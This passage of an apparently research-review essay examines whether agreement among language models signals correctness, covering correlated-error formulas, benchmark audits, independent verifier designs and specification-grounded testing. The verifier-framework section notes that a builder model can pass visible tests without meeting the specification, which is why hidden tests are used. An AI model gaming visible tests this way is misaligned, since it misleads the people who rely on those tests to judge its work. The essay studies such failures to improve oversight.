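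This spread makes the errors correlate. The variance of *p* is *a*(1 − *a*)/(*k* + 1), which is also the covariance between two models' errors. Each model's error has variance *a*(1 − *a*), and dividing the covariance by this gives

*ρ* = 1/(*k* + 1), so *k* = 1/*ρ* − 1

To find how often all the models err, we can take them one at a time. The first errs with probability 1 − *a*. Its failure suggests that the problem is hard, which makes the second more likely to err as well. After *j* failures in a row, the next model errs with probability

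((1 − *a*)*k* + *j*) / (*k* + *j*)

Multiplying these probabilities together gives the share of problems on which all *M* models err. They must also all give the shared wrong answer, each with probability *s*, so

Floor = *s*ᴹ × ∏ ((1 − *a*)*k* + *j*) / (*k* + *j*), for *j* = 0, 1, …, *M* − 1

Suppose that each model is right 80% of the time and that the models' errors have a correlation of 0.25. Then *k* = 3 and (1 − *a*)*k* = 0.6. The first model errs with probability 0.6/3 = 0.2. If it errs, the second errs with probability 1.6/4 = 0.4, and if both err, the third errs with probability 2.6/5 = 0.52. The product of these probabilities is 0.0416, so with *s* = 1 three models are wrong together on about 4.2% of problems. If the first nine models err, the tenth errs with probability 0.8.

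| Models | Independent errors, *s* = 1 | *ρ* = 0.25, *s* = 1 | *ρ* = 0.25, *s* = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.8% | 4.2% | 0.90% |
| 4 | 0.16% | 2.5% | 0.32% |
| 10 | 1 in 10 million | 0.40% | 1 in 41,000 |

A modest correlation makes ten models tens of thousands of times more likely to fail together than if they were independent. A lower *s* makes shared failure rare, since ten models that each choose the shared wrong answer 60% of the time will rarely all do so, but this assumes that *s* is the same for every problem. If every erring model instead gives the same wrong answer on 60% of problems, and wrong answers scatter on the other 40%, the average is still 0.6. The floor is then 0.6 × 4.2% = 2.5% for three models and 0.24% for ten, and the ten-model floor is about a hundred times the figure in the table. Misreadings seem likely to follow this pattern, because only some instructions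 have a tempting wrong reading.

The formula also describes only unanimous errors. With *s* = 1, these become rarer as the panel grows, but the majority would still be wrong on about 10% of problems however large the panel, because on those problems each model is more likely to err than not. A larger panel therefore mainly turns hidden errors into split votes. This helps if somebody investigates the splits, and it requires that at least some models can get each problem right. The beta distribution assumes this, since it treats no problem as beyond every model. A misreading shared by every available model would break the assumption, and the floor would then level off, as in Dietrich and List's jury.

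The inputs are also hard to measure. Liu estimates *s* as the share of wrong answers that fall in the largest group of identical wrong answers. When only one model errs, its answer is the largest group, so it seems to count towards *s* even though no other model shares the error. This may be why the estimate is 0.94 on GSM8K, where the panel rarely errs, and only 0.49 on GPQA. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) gives a more direct figure, reporting that the models failing a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. Better models may also lower the floor by less than their accuracy suggests, since *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that more accurate models agree more in their errors.

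### What unanimity was worth

To test the formula, Liu had the three jurors and Qwen3-235B each answer every problem once. For the predictions below, Liu allowed several competing wrong answers to each problem instead of one, which improved the fit considerably on MMLU-Pro.

| Benchmark | Unanimous answers | Wrong among unanimous | Floor, measured | Floor, predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 93.5% | 1.5% | 1.4% | 1.0% |
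| MATH-500 | 85.0% | 0.5% | 0.4% | 0.6% |
| OlympiadBench | 53.4% | 7.5% | 4.0% | 2.2% |
| AIME-2024 | 33.3% | 0% | 0% | 1.1% |
| AIME-2025 | 20.0% | 0% | 0% | 1.6% |
| GPQA Diamond | 13.1% | 23.1% | 3.0% | 3.0% |
| MMLU-Pro | 48.0% | 29.8% | 14.3% | 15.5% |

These results count against the strict claim that agreement between models is worthless. On MATH-500, the percentages imply that the panel was unanimous on 423 of the 478 problems where its most common answer was right, and on only 2 of the 22 where it was wrong. Across each benchmark as a whole, unanimity was more likely when the most common answer was right than when it was wrong, by a factor of nearly 10 on MATH-500, almost 6 on GPQA and almost 3 on MMLU-Pro.

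The floor can still make unanimous agreement look safer than it is, because its denominator is every problem. On GPQA the floor was 3%, but the panel was unanimous on only 26 of the 198 questions and wrong on 6 of those, so its unanimous answers were wrong nearly a quarter of the time. Agreement among repeated samples from one model can be even less reliable. In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, Ding (2026) drew 50 samples per GPQA question from GPT-4.1, and when at least 80% of them agreed, the answer was wrong 48% of the time.

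Liu also ran the panel on HumanEval+, an extended set of programming tasks, and counted programs as agreeing if they gave the same outputs on about 25 shared inputs per task. All four programs agreed on 147 of the 164 tasks, and 95.2% of those passed the benchmark's held-out tests, against 52.9% when the panel split. But the seven failures among the unanimous tasks were nearly half of the panel's 15 failures, so agreement was only about twice as likely when the program passed as when it failed, a likelihood ratio of about 2. On those seven tasks, 4.3% of the total, models from four developers wrote programs that behaved alike and were wrong. Liu didn't examine why, so some may have been misreadings and others ordinary bugs.

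#### The floor on mathematics

The results in *LLMs as a Jury* don't support its abstract's clean division between a near-zero floor on mathematics and a non-trivial one on science. The measured floor on OlympiadBench was 4.0% (27 of 674 problems), higher than on GPQA and almost twice what the formula predicted. An appendix reports no unanimous errors in 530 pooled mathematics problems, but the 0.4% figure for MATH-500 alone implies two. The zeros on AIME are based on only 16 unanimous answers. Even if one in six such answers were wrong, there would be a 5% chance of seeing no errors among 16.

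It is also unclear how many of the OlympiadBench cases were real errors, since Liu inspected only the GPQA ones. A faulty answer key can make a right answer look like a shared mistake. *From Small to Large* (2026) includes an audit of medical questions that twelve models had attempted. All twelve were marked wrong on 107 of them, and on 94 of these at least eight models gave the same answer. The auditor (Claude Opus 5.5) and a second reviewer told to defend the key both rejected the key's answer in 59 of the 94 cases.

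This audit flagged 46 of the 107 questions that every model missed as ambiguous or as having another equally defensible answer. It flagged none of the 60 sampled questions that every model got right for any reason. Underspecified questions may therefore be especially common among those that whole panels of models miss. But the researchers describe the audit as model-based, and a model auditor may interpret a question the same way the other models did.

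### The six unanimous errors on GPQA

*Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026) describes GPQA Diamond as a set of four-option questions in biology, physics and chemistry that two independent experts answered correctly and most skilled non-experts did not. The jurors probably never saw the options. Liu says that the grader matched letters, but the solver prompt has a place only for the problem, and the answers quoted in the case study are numbers and phrases. The panel's 37% accuracy also fits this explanation. *Truncated Reasoning Under a Budget* (Wang, Xue and colleagues, 2026) reports an average of 88.3% on the same benchmark for seven other models, most of them newer, that chose among the options.

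Liu may have made a well-specified benchmark partly underspecified by leaving out the answer options. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, found that many GPQA questions rely on the options to show what style of answer the author wants and how specific it should be. Their two annotators agreed on only 126 GPQA Diamond questions that were specific enough to have a single answer without the options.

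The clearest example is the enthalpy question, which requires using bond energies to calculate a compound's enthalpy of formation, the heat absorbed or released when the compound forms from its elements. All four models answered 1900 kJ per mole, while the answer key gives 11.44 kJ per gram. These values are equivalent, since one mole of the compound has a mass of about 166 grams, so the models' chemistry and arithmetic were right. They followed the textbook convention of reporting the value per mole, but the question's author wanted it per gram.

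This is a shared misreading in the sense used here, provided that nothing in the question asked for an answer per gram. It is a mild one, since anyone with a periodic table could convert the answer. But a fifth solver, human or model, would most likely also have written 1900. Seeing "11.44 kJ/g" among the options would have shown at once that an answer per gram was possible.

The other five cases are more mixed. *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (2025) separates ambiguous questions and wrong keys from grading faults, where a program rejects a right answer because of its format. Two of the six are grading faults. In one, the models answered "1, 2, and 4" and the key was "1, 2, 4". In the other, they gave both correct pH values for a titration, but in a sentence. Removing these two leaves 4 of 198, or 2.0%.

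One astronomy question describes an absorption line with an energy of 3.9 millionths of an electronvolt, seen in an object 2.1 billion parsecs away. All four models connected it with the 21 cm line of hydrogen, while the answer key lists the cold atomic gas between stars. The models probably identified the line correctly, because a 21 cm photon starts with about 5.9 millionths of an electronvolt, and the expansion of the universe would reduce that to roughly the observed energy over that distance. Cold hydrogen gas absorbs at 21 cm, so the answers may have differed from the key mainly in naming the line rather than the gas. If the models instead chose the wrong kind of gas, they lacked knowledge. Liu's description is too short to show which happened.

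On a chemistry question, all four identified the right fluorinated product but left out the labels that describe its arrangement in space. Perhaps they couldn't work out the arrangement, or the question didn't make clear, once its answer options were removed, that the author wanted it.

The last case looks most like a mistake in physics. It asks how many revolutions a particle makes in a synchrocyclotron, a type of accelerator. All four models answered 2,500, but the answer in the key is 3,536. The key's answer is larger by a factor of the square root of 2, which suggests that the models shared a different assumption about the accelerating voltage rather than each making an arithmetic error. If the question stated the key's assumption, the models misapplied the physics, but if it left the assumption open, this was a misreading too.

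Of the four remaining cases, one is fairly clearly a misreading, two could be misreadings of how specific the answer should be, and one is probably a physics error. Liu describes all four as shared conventions or heuristics, which is reasonable, but that description covers both gaps in knowledge and unintended readings. The answer keys are also open to doubt. In *FindTheFlaws* (2025), experts who rechecked GPQA Diamond set aside seven of its 198 questions, more than the whole corrected floor, because they disagreed with the question writers.

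The hidden options could also be evidence for the jury. If many of the questions were underspecified without them, the panel mostly responded by splitting, which would be a useful warning. It was unanimous on only 13% of questions. But a grader built to match letters may have counted differently worded versions of one answer as disagreement, so the splits are hard to interpret.

### When the instruction itself is open

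Liu measured *s* on benchmarks whose questions are supposed to have one right answer. It could be quite different for underspecified instructions, and nobody seems to have measured that directly. The closest evidence is in *Not What You Meant* (Bao, Mensfelt and colleagues, 2026), which studied the word "not" in sets of logical rules.

Suppose there are two rules: the alarm is on if the light is not on, and the light is on if the alarm is not on. Either device could be on while the other is off, so whether the alarm is on depends on how the rules are read. On a credulous reading the answer is yes, because the alarm is on in at least one consistent arrangement. On a skeptical reading it is no, because the alarm is not on in every one. The well-founded reading leaves the answer undetermined. On the closed-world reading, a program tries to prove each statement and treats failure as "not", which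 here makes it loop.

Bao and colleagues generated 120 rule sets and used solvers to certify the answer to each under four readings, which give different answers on 90 of the sets. When the prompt named no reading, Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol gave the same answer as each other on all 120. Their answers matched the credulous and skeptical readings on 60 rule sets each and the other two on 90 each. When the prompt named a reading, both models were right every time, so they could follow any of the four but shared the same default when none was named.

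Suppose the credulous reading of these questions had been the intended one. The two models, from competing companies, would have agreed on the wrong answer to half of the questions, and whenever either was wrong, the other would have given the same wrong answer. Adding OpenAI's o4-mini as a third juror would have helped little. From the published counts, all three would still have agreed on a wrong answer to 56 of the 120 questions, or 47%. If the well-founded reading had been the intended one, the figure would be 30 of 120, or 25%.

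These shares are high partly because Bao and colleagues chose rule sets on which the readings diverge and offered only three possible answers. The rules are also artificial, and no real author had a reading in mind. Three smaller open models gave more varied answers, so a panel that included them would have disagreed more often. But even when the prompt named the reading, the best of the three followed it only 59–74% of the time, depending on the reading, so their disagreement would have been a poor guide to what an author meant.

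## The view that a checker needs separate information more than a different model

In Bao and colleagues' experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol shared a default reading of "not", but each followed whichever reading the prompt named. Both could apply the intended reading, but they didn't know which one it was unless the prompt specified it. A third view holds that this is the usual problem, so what a checker knows matters more than who trained it. On this view, the checker can be a fresh copy of the same model, but it should work out what the instruction requires before it sees the implementer's code, tests or reasoning.

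### Why the checker should read the instruction first

Code settles every question that the instruction leaves open. Suppose a tester for task 294 hasn't seen any code and wants to try a list that contains a decimal. To write down the expected output, it has to decide whether decimals count. It may decide that they do, as Claude did, but it has at least noticed the question and could ask the author. A tester that reads the largest-number program first can copy the expected output from the program's behaviour, because the code has already settled the question.

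This copying is common when a tester has only the code. Charoosaei, Richter and Papadakis (2026), in *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing*, planted small faults in 145 past changes to three Python libraries and had Claude Haiku 4.5 write tests from the faulty code. Depending on the library, 8–17% of the tests enforced the fault, passing on the faulty code and failing on the correct code. Only 2.4–4.8% did the reverse and revealed it. The procedure encouraged this result because the model revised each test until it passed on the code it was given, but ordinary test generators work the same way.

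A specification helps less than one might expect if the checker also sees wrong code. In *SpecGuardBench*, Zhong, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave four coding agents a written requirement and a program, and told them to treat the requirement as the standard. The agents had to write checks that rejected a program that broke the requirement and accepted any that met it. The researchers ran the agents twice on each of 100 tasks, once with a correct program and once with one that broke the requirement.

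| Agent's model | Checks right, correct program shown | Checks right, wrong program shown |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-sol | 65% | 46% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 52% | 21% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 52% | 28% |
| GLM-5.3 | 68% | 39% |

When their own checks rejected the wrong program, Claude Opus 5 and GLM-5.3 nearly always blamed the checks. The other two models blamed the program and kept detecting most violations, but their checks also rejected the correct program much more often. Zhong and colleagues never hid the program altogether, so their experiment shows the harm wrong code does but not how well the agents would have done with the requirement alone.

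The implementer's explanations can mislead a checker too. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) reports cases in which code review agents trusted a misleading comment or description of a change and missed the bug.

Checking doesn't require a second model. *VeriHarness* (2026) lists four reasons why a verifier can catch errors that the same model made as a generator. It can compare attempts that disagree, focus on one claim, look up a source that no attempt used, and follow checks that people wrote. The last two are much more useful against a shared misreading, because they can give the verifier information that the generator lacked. Comparing attempts helps only if some attempt took the other reading, and focusing on a claim doesn't change what the claim is checked against.

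### Sion and April's framework

Sion and April turn this idea into a full release process. A builder writes the program, a verifier gathers evidence about it, and a person decides whether to release it. The process has to achieve two things. The specification *S*, together with assumptions *W* about the environment, must guarantee the requirement *R*, and the program *P* must satisfy the specification:

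*S* ∧ *W* ⊨ *R* and *P* ⊨ *S*

Sion and April divide the distance between what people want and what the software does in use into four gaps:

- The requirement gap lies between what people want and what the specification says. A person narrows it by approving a list of what the verifier must demonstrate, and the verifier reports any ambiguities it finds.
- The conformance gap lies between the specification and the program. The verifier's tests address this one directly.
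- The evaluation gap lies between the tests that the builder can see and the specification. A builder can pass the visible tests without satisfying the specification, so the verifier keeps its own tests hidden.
- The model gap lies between the assumed environment and the real one, and only experience in use can reveal it.

A verifier may catch a misreading that contradicts the specification, which falls in the conformance gap. If the specification permits the misreading, as in task 294, the error falls in the requirement gap, and the verifier can at most ask for clarification.

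Verification has two phases. In Phase A, the verifier receives the specification, the approved list and the program's public interface, but not its code. It writes tests and general properties that the program must satisfy. In Phase B, it can read the code and add tests, but it can't change the tests or properties from Phase A. For example, it may make small deliberate changes to the program, called mutants, and write new tests for any mutant that the existing tests don't detect. Phase A checks the program against the specification, and Phase B checks whether the tests would detect a violation.

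The builder never sees the verifier's tests. When one fails, the builder learns the input, the program's behaviour and the guarantee it violated, which is enough to fix the fault but not to tailor the program to the test. The verifier never repairs anything, because it would then be a second builder checking its own work. The builder's own tests never count as sufficient evidence, and *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (Cuadron and Gupta, 2026) supports this rule. The study ran ten coding agents through chains of 20 requests and found that they submitted work once their own tests passed, although those tests barely lowered the chance of a missed mistake.

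Sion and April adapt three kinds of independence from an engineering standard for verification. Technical independence means the verifier doesn't share the builder's conversation, reasoning or files, and it may also mean using a different model. Managerial independence means the builder's process can't start, configure or stop the verifier. Incentive independence means the verifier gains nothing when the builder succeeds. Their experiment covers only technical independence, and tests whether a fresh context is enough or a different model adds something.

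### The preregistered study

The experiment used three small Python services, each with ten written requirements. Sion and April wrote the first, which handles documents and payments. Two outside models wrote the others, which handle room booking and equipment loans. The services came with 14, 17 and 15 planted faults, 46 in total. Each fault was one small edit that made a correct program fail a hidden set of tests while still passing the visible ones.

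Claude Sonnet 5.5 built each service five times and wrote its own tests. GPT-5.5 and fresh copies of Sonnet 5.5 then wrote tests under several conditions. The table shows the percentage of planted faults that each set of tests detected, counting only tests that accepted the correct program.

| Who wrote the tests | Documents | Booking | Loans | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The builder | 77.1% | 84.7% | 93.3% | 85.1% |
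| Fresh Sonnet 5.5, Phase A only | 84.3% | 94.1% | 93.3% | 90.6% |
| Fresh Sonnet 5.5, Phase B only | 91.4% | 96.5% | 93.3% | 93.7% |
| Fresh Sonnet 5.5, both phases | 92.9% | 100.0% | 93.3% | 95.4% |
| GPT-5.5, both phases | 72.9% | 91.8% | 90.7% | 85.1% |

Before the experiment, Sion and April registered two comparisons and a sign test for each. The test averages each fault's detection over the five runs, then counts the faults on which each side did better, ignoring ties. The two-phase Sonnet verifier did better than the builder's tests on 11 faults, worse on 1 and the same on 34. If neither side were better, a split at least as uneven as 11 to 1 would occur about 0.6% of the time. Against GPT-5.5, the Sonnet verifier did better on 13 faults, worse on none and the same on 33, a split even less likely by chance (p = 0.0005 after correction for two tests).

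The first result depends on only 12 faults, because the rest were ties. None of the 12 come from the loans service, where the builder and the Sonnet verifier detected the same 14 of 15 faults in every run. On the two services that outside models wrote, the count was 7 to 0, and all seven faults were in the booking service.

The two sides differed mostly on faults in behaviours that the builder had implemented correctly but hadn't tested. For example, the payments service uses a key to stop a retried payment from going through twice, and the specification ties that key to the user, not the login session. The builder got this right every time, but its tests never caught the fault when the researchers tied the key, or a similar marker for paging through results, to the session instead. The two-phase Sonnet verifier caught it in 6 of 10 chances.

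It is less clear that the fresh context caused the improvement. The two-phase verifier typically used about 126,000 tokens on top of the building phase, and it received up to six mutants that its tests had missed. The builder had no extra budget for testing, and no condition gave it the same budget and mutants in its original conversation. A fresh context is not sufficient on its own, because GPT-5.5 also had one, along with both phases, yet on average it detected no more than the builder's own tests.

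#### False oracles and a faulty harness

A verifier that reads the specification for itself can misread it. Sion and April call a test a false oracle if it encodes a wrong reading and so fails on the correct program. At first, 7–11% of the verifiers' tests seemed to be false oracles, depending on the condition. But 282 of those 323 tests failed because the researchers' own software called every test without arguments, so tests designed to run over a list of inputs crashed on every program. In one run, the builder correctly diagnosed the problem and refused to change its code.

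Genuine false oracles made up 0.7–2.3% of the tests. Sion and April then ran the crashed tests properly and rescored everything without calling any model. The counts became 11 to 0 against the builder's tests and 10 to 0 against GPT-5.5, so the defect had slightly understated the first result and overstated the second.

A low rate of false oracles per test can still cause trouble, because one failing test is enough to block a release. Even after the correction, the two-phase Sonnet verifier's tests would have blocked a correct program in 8 of 15 runs. Most of the false oracles required behavior that the specification leaves open, such as accepting passwords with characters that can't be encoded. The verifier had filled a gap with its own reading, as an implementer does. The measured rate may also be too low, since a test that fills a gap the same way the reference program does looks valid.

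### Noticing what the specification leaves open

Phase A detected fewer planted faults than Phase B. This seems to be weak evidence against reading the specification first, because the builder's programs were correct and a verifier that read the code had no errors to copy. Phase A was better at noticing that instructions were underspecified, which matters more for such instructions than detecting planted faults. It raised at least one open question in 91.1% of runs.

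Most of those questions could have been trivial, so Sion and April had also deliberately left five points in the documents service open. The Sonnet verifiers that read the specification first asked what "case-insensitive" means beyond basic English characters in 7 of 10 runs, and whether an empty payment key is valid in 8 of 10. The builder never raised either point. The Sonnet verifier that had the code from the start found more faults but never raised either point, probably because the code already contained an answer to each.

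This is the most direct evidence for interpreting the specification before seeing the code, but it comes from five runs per condition on one service. GPT-5.5 also read the specification first, and it never flagged either point. No verifier flagged the open question Sion and April use to illustrate their framework, which is whether an administrator may read everyone's documents. Flagging a question also helps only if it reaches someone who knows the answer.

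### What the study could not test

The builder never misread the specification. Its final program passed every visible and hidden test in all 15 runs, so the verifiers had only the planted faults to detect. The study shows that a fresh copy can find holes in the builder's tests, but not that it can catch a misreading. If Sonnet 5.5 had misread a requirement, a second copy might have misread it in the same way, and the faulty program would then have passed that copy's frozen Phase A tests. Sion and April say they didn't observe this kind of failure and would need harder tasks to measure it.

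The closest case to a misreading came from a pilot on 20 benchmark tasks. The builder failed one, an MBPP task whose hidden tests require a particular behaviour when a number *k* is negative, which the description doesn't specify. Sion and April attribute the failure to tests that go beyond the specification. But if those tests reflect what the task's author wanted, this is the same kind of case as task 294.

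The comparison between providers involved only one pair of models, so GPT-5.5 may simply have been the weaker tester. It also used about 70,000 tokens, little more than half as many as the Sonnet verifier. *SWE Refactor Bench* (2026) suggests that a verifier's strength matters a great deal. Six verifiers examined the same 88 pieces of work. Changing the verifier's model shifted the share of work in which it found a fault by about thirty percentage points, while changing the prompt and effort shifted it by about two. The verifiers were not more lenient towards models of their own family, finding faults in 33.9% of those models' work and 34.3% of the rest. So using a stronger model as the checker may help even if using a different model of similar strength does not.

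Other evidence on fresh contexts is weaker. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) tested reviews of 30 pieces of code, documentation and presentation scripts by Claude Opus 4.6, with five errors planted in each. Reviews were scored by F1, which combines the share of errors found with the share of findings that were right. Opus scored 28.6% in a fresh session and 27.1% in the session that had produced the work, a difference that could easily be chance. GPT-5.4, with the same prompt as the fresh session, scored 32.1%, also not significantly different. *Cross-Context Review* (Song, 2026) originally reported a clear advantage for fresh sessions over a single self-review, but its second version withdrew that claim after excluding a run with doubtful records. A second review in the original session did score significantly worse, at 21.7%.

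A different model seemed to find different errors. One Opus review and one GPT-5.4 review together found 85 of the 150 errors, while two fresh Opus reviews found 64. However, two GPT-5.4 reviews did nearly as well as the mixed pair, so the gain may have come from GPT-5.4 being the stronger reviewer.

Song's fresh reviewers also saw only the finished work, not the request behind it. Hiding the implementer's reasoning can keep a checker from adopting it, but a checker without the request can't tell whether someone misread the request.

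### Tests grounded in a specification

The studies so far mostly vary what is hidden from a checker. In *Specification Grounding Drives Test Effectiveness for LLM Code*, Haeri and Ghelichi (2026) instead gave some checkers extra information about the intended result. A model first wrote a small function from a short request, or ticket, that left out some edge cases. One task was to force a number into the range from *lo* to *hi*. The full specification requires an error if *lo* is greater than *hi*, but the ticket doesn't mention this requirement, and every model's first draft missed it.

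A separate tester, always Claude Sonnet 4.6, then wrote tests without seeing the code. In the main comparison, it received the ticket plus either an instruction to cover invalid inputs and edge cases or the full specification, a list of about five rules. It wrote the same number of tests either way. Failed tests went back to the coding model for repair, and code counted as correct if it passed a hidden, hand-written test suite. Across eight tasks, 30 of the 48 first drafts were faulty.

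| What the tester received | Faulty drafts caught |
|---|---|
| Ticket only | 0 of 30 |
| Ticket, with twice as many tests | 3 of 30 |
| Ticket, with an instruction to plan the cases first | 2 of 30 |
| Ticket, with an instruction to test edge cases | 18 of 30 |
| Ticket and specification, as a paragraph | 27 of 30 |
| Ticket and specification, as rules | 30 of 30 |

After one round of repair, 60% of the programs were correct with the edge-case instruction and 100% with the rules. When the researchers gave the edge-case condition a second round and added a third coding model, the gap was 38 percentage points for each of the three Claude models. The paragraph result shows that most of the improvement came from the content of the specification, and turning it into a list added little. Across a larger set of 18 tasks, the rules improved the final code on nine and made no difference on the other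 nine.

The tester did not have to be a different model. When Sonnet tested faulty drafts it had written itself, it caught 7 of 15 with the edge-case instruction and all 15 with the rules. In a further experiment, GPT-5.3-codex and Gemini 3.5 Flash each wrote, tested and repaired its own code. With the rules, GPT-5.3-codex caught all 18 of its faulty drafts, up from 16, and Gemini 3.5 Flash caught all 24 of its own, up from 20.

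The rules also kept wrong code from misleading the tester. Haeri and Ghelichi showed it the code for 24 faulty drafts before it wrote its tests. Without the rules, it caught none of the drafts, though it had caught 7 when the code was hidden. With the rules, it caught all 24 whether or not it saw the code. The rules also made it less likely to reject good code. On three trickier tasks, the tester failed correct programs in 33% of checks without the rules, because it had guessed the expected behaviour wrongly, and in none with them.

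These results show the value of knowing something about the intended result that the implementer didn't know. They don't show that a fresh context helps, because both testers had one. The rules served as an independent reference, and the tester's performance depended on their quality. When the researchers removed the rules about invalid inputs from the specification, the tester caught 6 of the 30 faulty drafts instead of all of them.

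The size of the benefit is uncertain. When Haeri and Ghelichi repeated the test on the same 30 drafts through a different service, Sonnet 4.6 caught all of them even without the rules, compared with 18 in the main experiment. Five of the six testers on that service caught more with the rules, by up to 50 points. The functions were also small, with only a few rules each. *How effective are traditional test criteria at detecting bugs in large language models generated code?* (2026) reports a much less encouraging result for other model-written programs, where test suites caught at most about 30% of faults, even with explicit specifications and inputs that triggered the faults.

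The rules made no difference where the instruction was already complete. The models made no mistakes in 45 valid submissions on eight tasks whose difficulty lay in the algorithm, so there was nothing to catch. On 24 problems from the HumanEval benchmark, five models produced 22 faulty programs in 360 attempts. Testers with the rules caught 13, and those without the rules caught 14. The faults were mostly ordinary logic errors, which any test that runs the relevant code can reveal.

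Haeri and Ghelichi asked Sonnet 4.6 to write the missing rules from the ticket alone, and tests based on its rules caught only 47% of the faulty drafts. For the range task, it wrote a harmless rule about *lo* being equal to *hi* and none about *lo* being greater. When they asked it to concentrate on errors and boundaries, the tests caught every faulty draft but also rejected 33% of the correct ones. One invented rule made a Roman numeral parser case-sensitive, so a test rejected "iv", which the real specification accepts. The model could list what the ticket left out, but it had to guess what the author wanted in those cases.

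## Does a wrong reading show as disagreement between repeated samples?

A person could have confirmed or corrected Sonnet 4.6's guesses about the missing rules, but only if something had prompted a question. Many automatic methods look for a reason to ask by giving one model the same instruction several times and treating disagreement between the results as a sign that the instruction is ambiguous or the answer is wrong.

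*ClarifyGPT* (2023) does this for code. It samples several programs, runs them on generated test inputs and groups together the programs whose outputs match. If all the outputs match, it treats the instruction as unambiguous and asks nothing. Otherwise, it picks one program from each group, and a model uses the differences between them to write clarifying questions. Related methods use the groups to rewrite an unclear description or to estimate whether a program is correct.

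Disagreement is good evidence of error, because if only one output is right for a given input, two programs that return different outputs can't both be correct. Agreement is harder to interpret, since Claude's programs for task 294 all matched and were all wrong.

### How often samples agree on a wrong program

Richter and Papadakis measured how often this happens with Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-4.1-mini and Qwen3-32B. They used 378 MBPP tasks, 164 HumanEval tasks and 182 LiveCodeBench competition problems published after the models' training data ended, along with deliberately underspecified versions of each benchmark. The three MBPP versions (ambiguous, incomplete and contradictory) came from *When Prompts Go Wrong*, in which GPT-4 rewrote the descriptions and five researchers reviewed them. The other two came from *When Prompt Under-Specification Improves Code Correctness* (2026). In every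 version, the original benchmark's tests defined the intended behaviour.

The procedure draws programs one at a time and compares each new one with the first on the benchmark's test inputs. It stops as soon as a program behaves differently, because the difference reveals a second interpretation. If all *k* programs match, it records a collapse. By default, *k* was ten and the temperature was 0.8.

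With the original descriptions, all ten programs behaved in the same wrong way on about 3% of HumanEval tasks, 10–16% of MBPP tasks and 18–32% of LiveCodeBench tasks. They did so on 23–55% of the underspecified MBPP tasks, depending on the model and the type of flaw.

Underspecification made the programs more varied on average. For Claude, the chance that two programs would differ on a random test input was 2.79 times as high as with the original descriptions. But often none of the programs was the intended one. On the ambiguous MBPP tasks, Claude's first attempt was right 44% of the time, down from about 80% on the originals. Even with 25 attempts per task, Claude got at least one right on only 52% of the tasks.

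The published results for GPT-4.1-mini also show what share of its failures gave no warning. The last column gives this share, which is the rate of unanimous failure divided by the failure rate of a single attempt.

| Descriptions | Single attempt wrong | All ten alike and wrong | Failures with no disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| MBPP, original | 24.2% | 11.1% | 46% |
| MBPP, ambiguous | 63.6% | 23.0% | 36% |
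| MBPP, incomplete | 67.3% | 32.3% | 48% |
| MBPP, contradictory | 88.8% | 49.7% | 56% |
| HumanEval, original | 15.9% | 3.0% | 19% |
| HumanEval, underspecified | 28.6% | 11.0% | 38% |
| LiveCodeBench, original | 71.9% | 32.4% | 45% |
| LiveCodeBench, underspecified | 74.8% | 31.9% | 43% |

On MBPP, unanimous failures rose mostly because failures of every kind rose. Checking for disagreement between samples missed roughly half of all failures, whether or not the description was flawed. On HumanEval, however, it was about twice as likely to miss a failure when the description was underspecified.

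GPT-4.1-mini wrote ten matching programs for about half of the ambiguous MBPP tasks, and 46% of those sets were wrong. The error rate among matching sets was 87% for contradictory tasks but only 14% for underspecified HumanEval tasks, whose descriptions include examples that help fill the gaps.

In the paper's results, the success rates for Qwen3 and GPT-4.1-mini on the incomplete MBPP tasks are identical to one decimal place at all four sample sizes, and on the contradictory tasks they differ by at most 0.1 points. Two different models are unlikely to match so closely, so the table may contain a copying error. It seems safer to treat the results on these two task versions as evidence from two models rather than three.

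### What ten agreeing samples rule out

Ten matching programs might only mean that the sample was too small. Suppose that a model has a probability ε of writing a program that behaves differently from the ones seen so far. The probability that *k* independent samples all miss it is (1 − ε)ᵏ. To be 95% confident of catching such a program, we need this probability to be at most δ = 0.05, which gives

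*k* = log δ / log(1 − ε), rounded up

We can also solve for ε to find which values a given number of samples rules out. The costs in the table are Richter and Papadakis's estimates for running Claude Sonnet 4.5 on the 378 MBPP tasks.

| Matching samples | Chance of a different program that they exclude | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | above 45% | $6.52 |
| 10 | above 26% | $13.04 |
| 25 | above 11% | $32.60 |
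| 300 | above 1% | $391 |

Ten matching samples can easily miss another interpretation. If the model would adopt a second reading 20% of the time, all ten samples would miss it about 11% of the time, rising to 60% if the model would adopt that reading only 5% of the time.

Drawing more samples, even 300, helps only if the model sometimes writes the intended program or a different wrong one. With the original MBPP descriptions, going from 10 to 25 samples reduced GPT-4.1-mini's unanimous failures from 11.1% to 8.5% of tasks, but on HumanEval the rate stayed at 3.0%. Raising the temperature from 0.2 to 1.0 reduced the MBPP rate from 15.1% to 10.3% at no extra cost. The bound concerns what a model is likely to write and can't show whether the author would agree.

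The rate of unanimous failures also depends on the test inputs. Someone using these methods in practice has no official test suite, so Richter and Papadakis repeated the comparison for Claude with 1,000 generated inputs per task. Unanimous failures became 1.03 to 1.14 times as common on most of the underspecified versions, but fell by about half on LiveCodeBench. For many of those LiveCodeBench problems, Claude's programs behaved differently from one another, but the differences didn't appear on the official inputs.

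### Hard problems and arbitrary intentions

The LiveCodeBench results are weak evidence about whether ambiguity produces disagreement. Underspecification changed the rate of unanimous failure by a factor of only 0.92 to 1.00, so most of what caused the failures was already present in the original problems. GPT-4.1-mini solved just 28% of those problems on its first attempt, and many of its matching wrong programs probably came from failing to find the right algorithm. The underspecified versions may also have added little ambiguity, since they reduced its success rate by only 3 points. The failures still count against using agreement as a sign of correctness.

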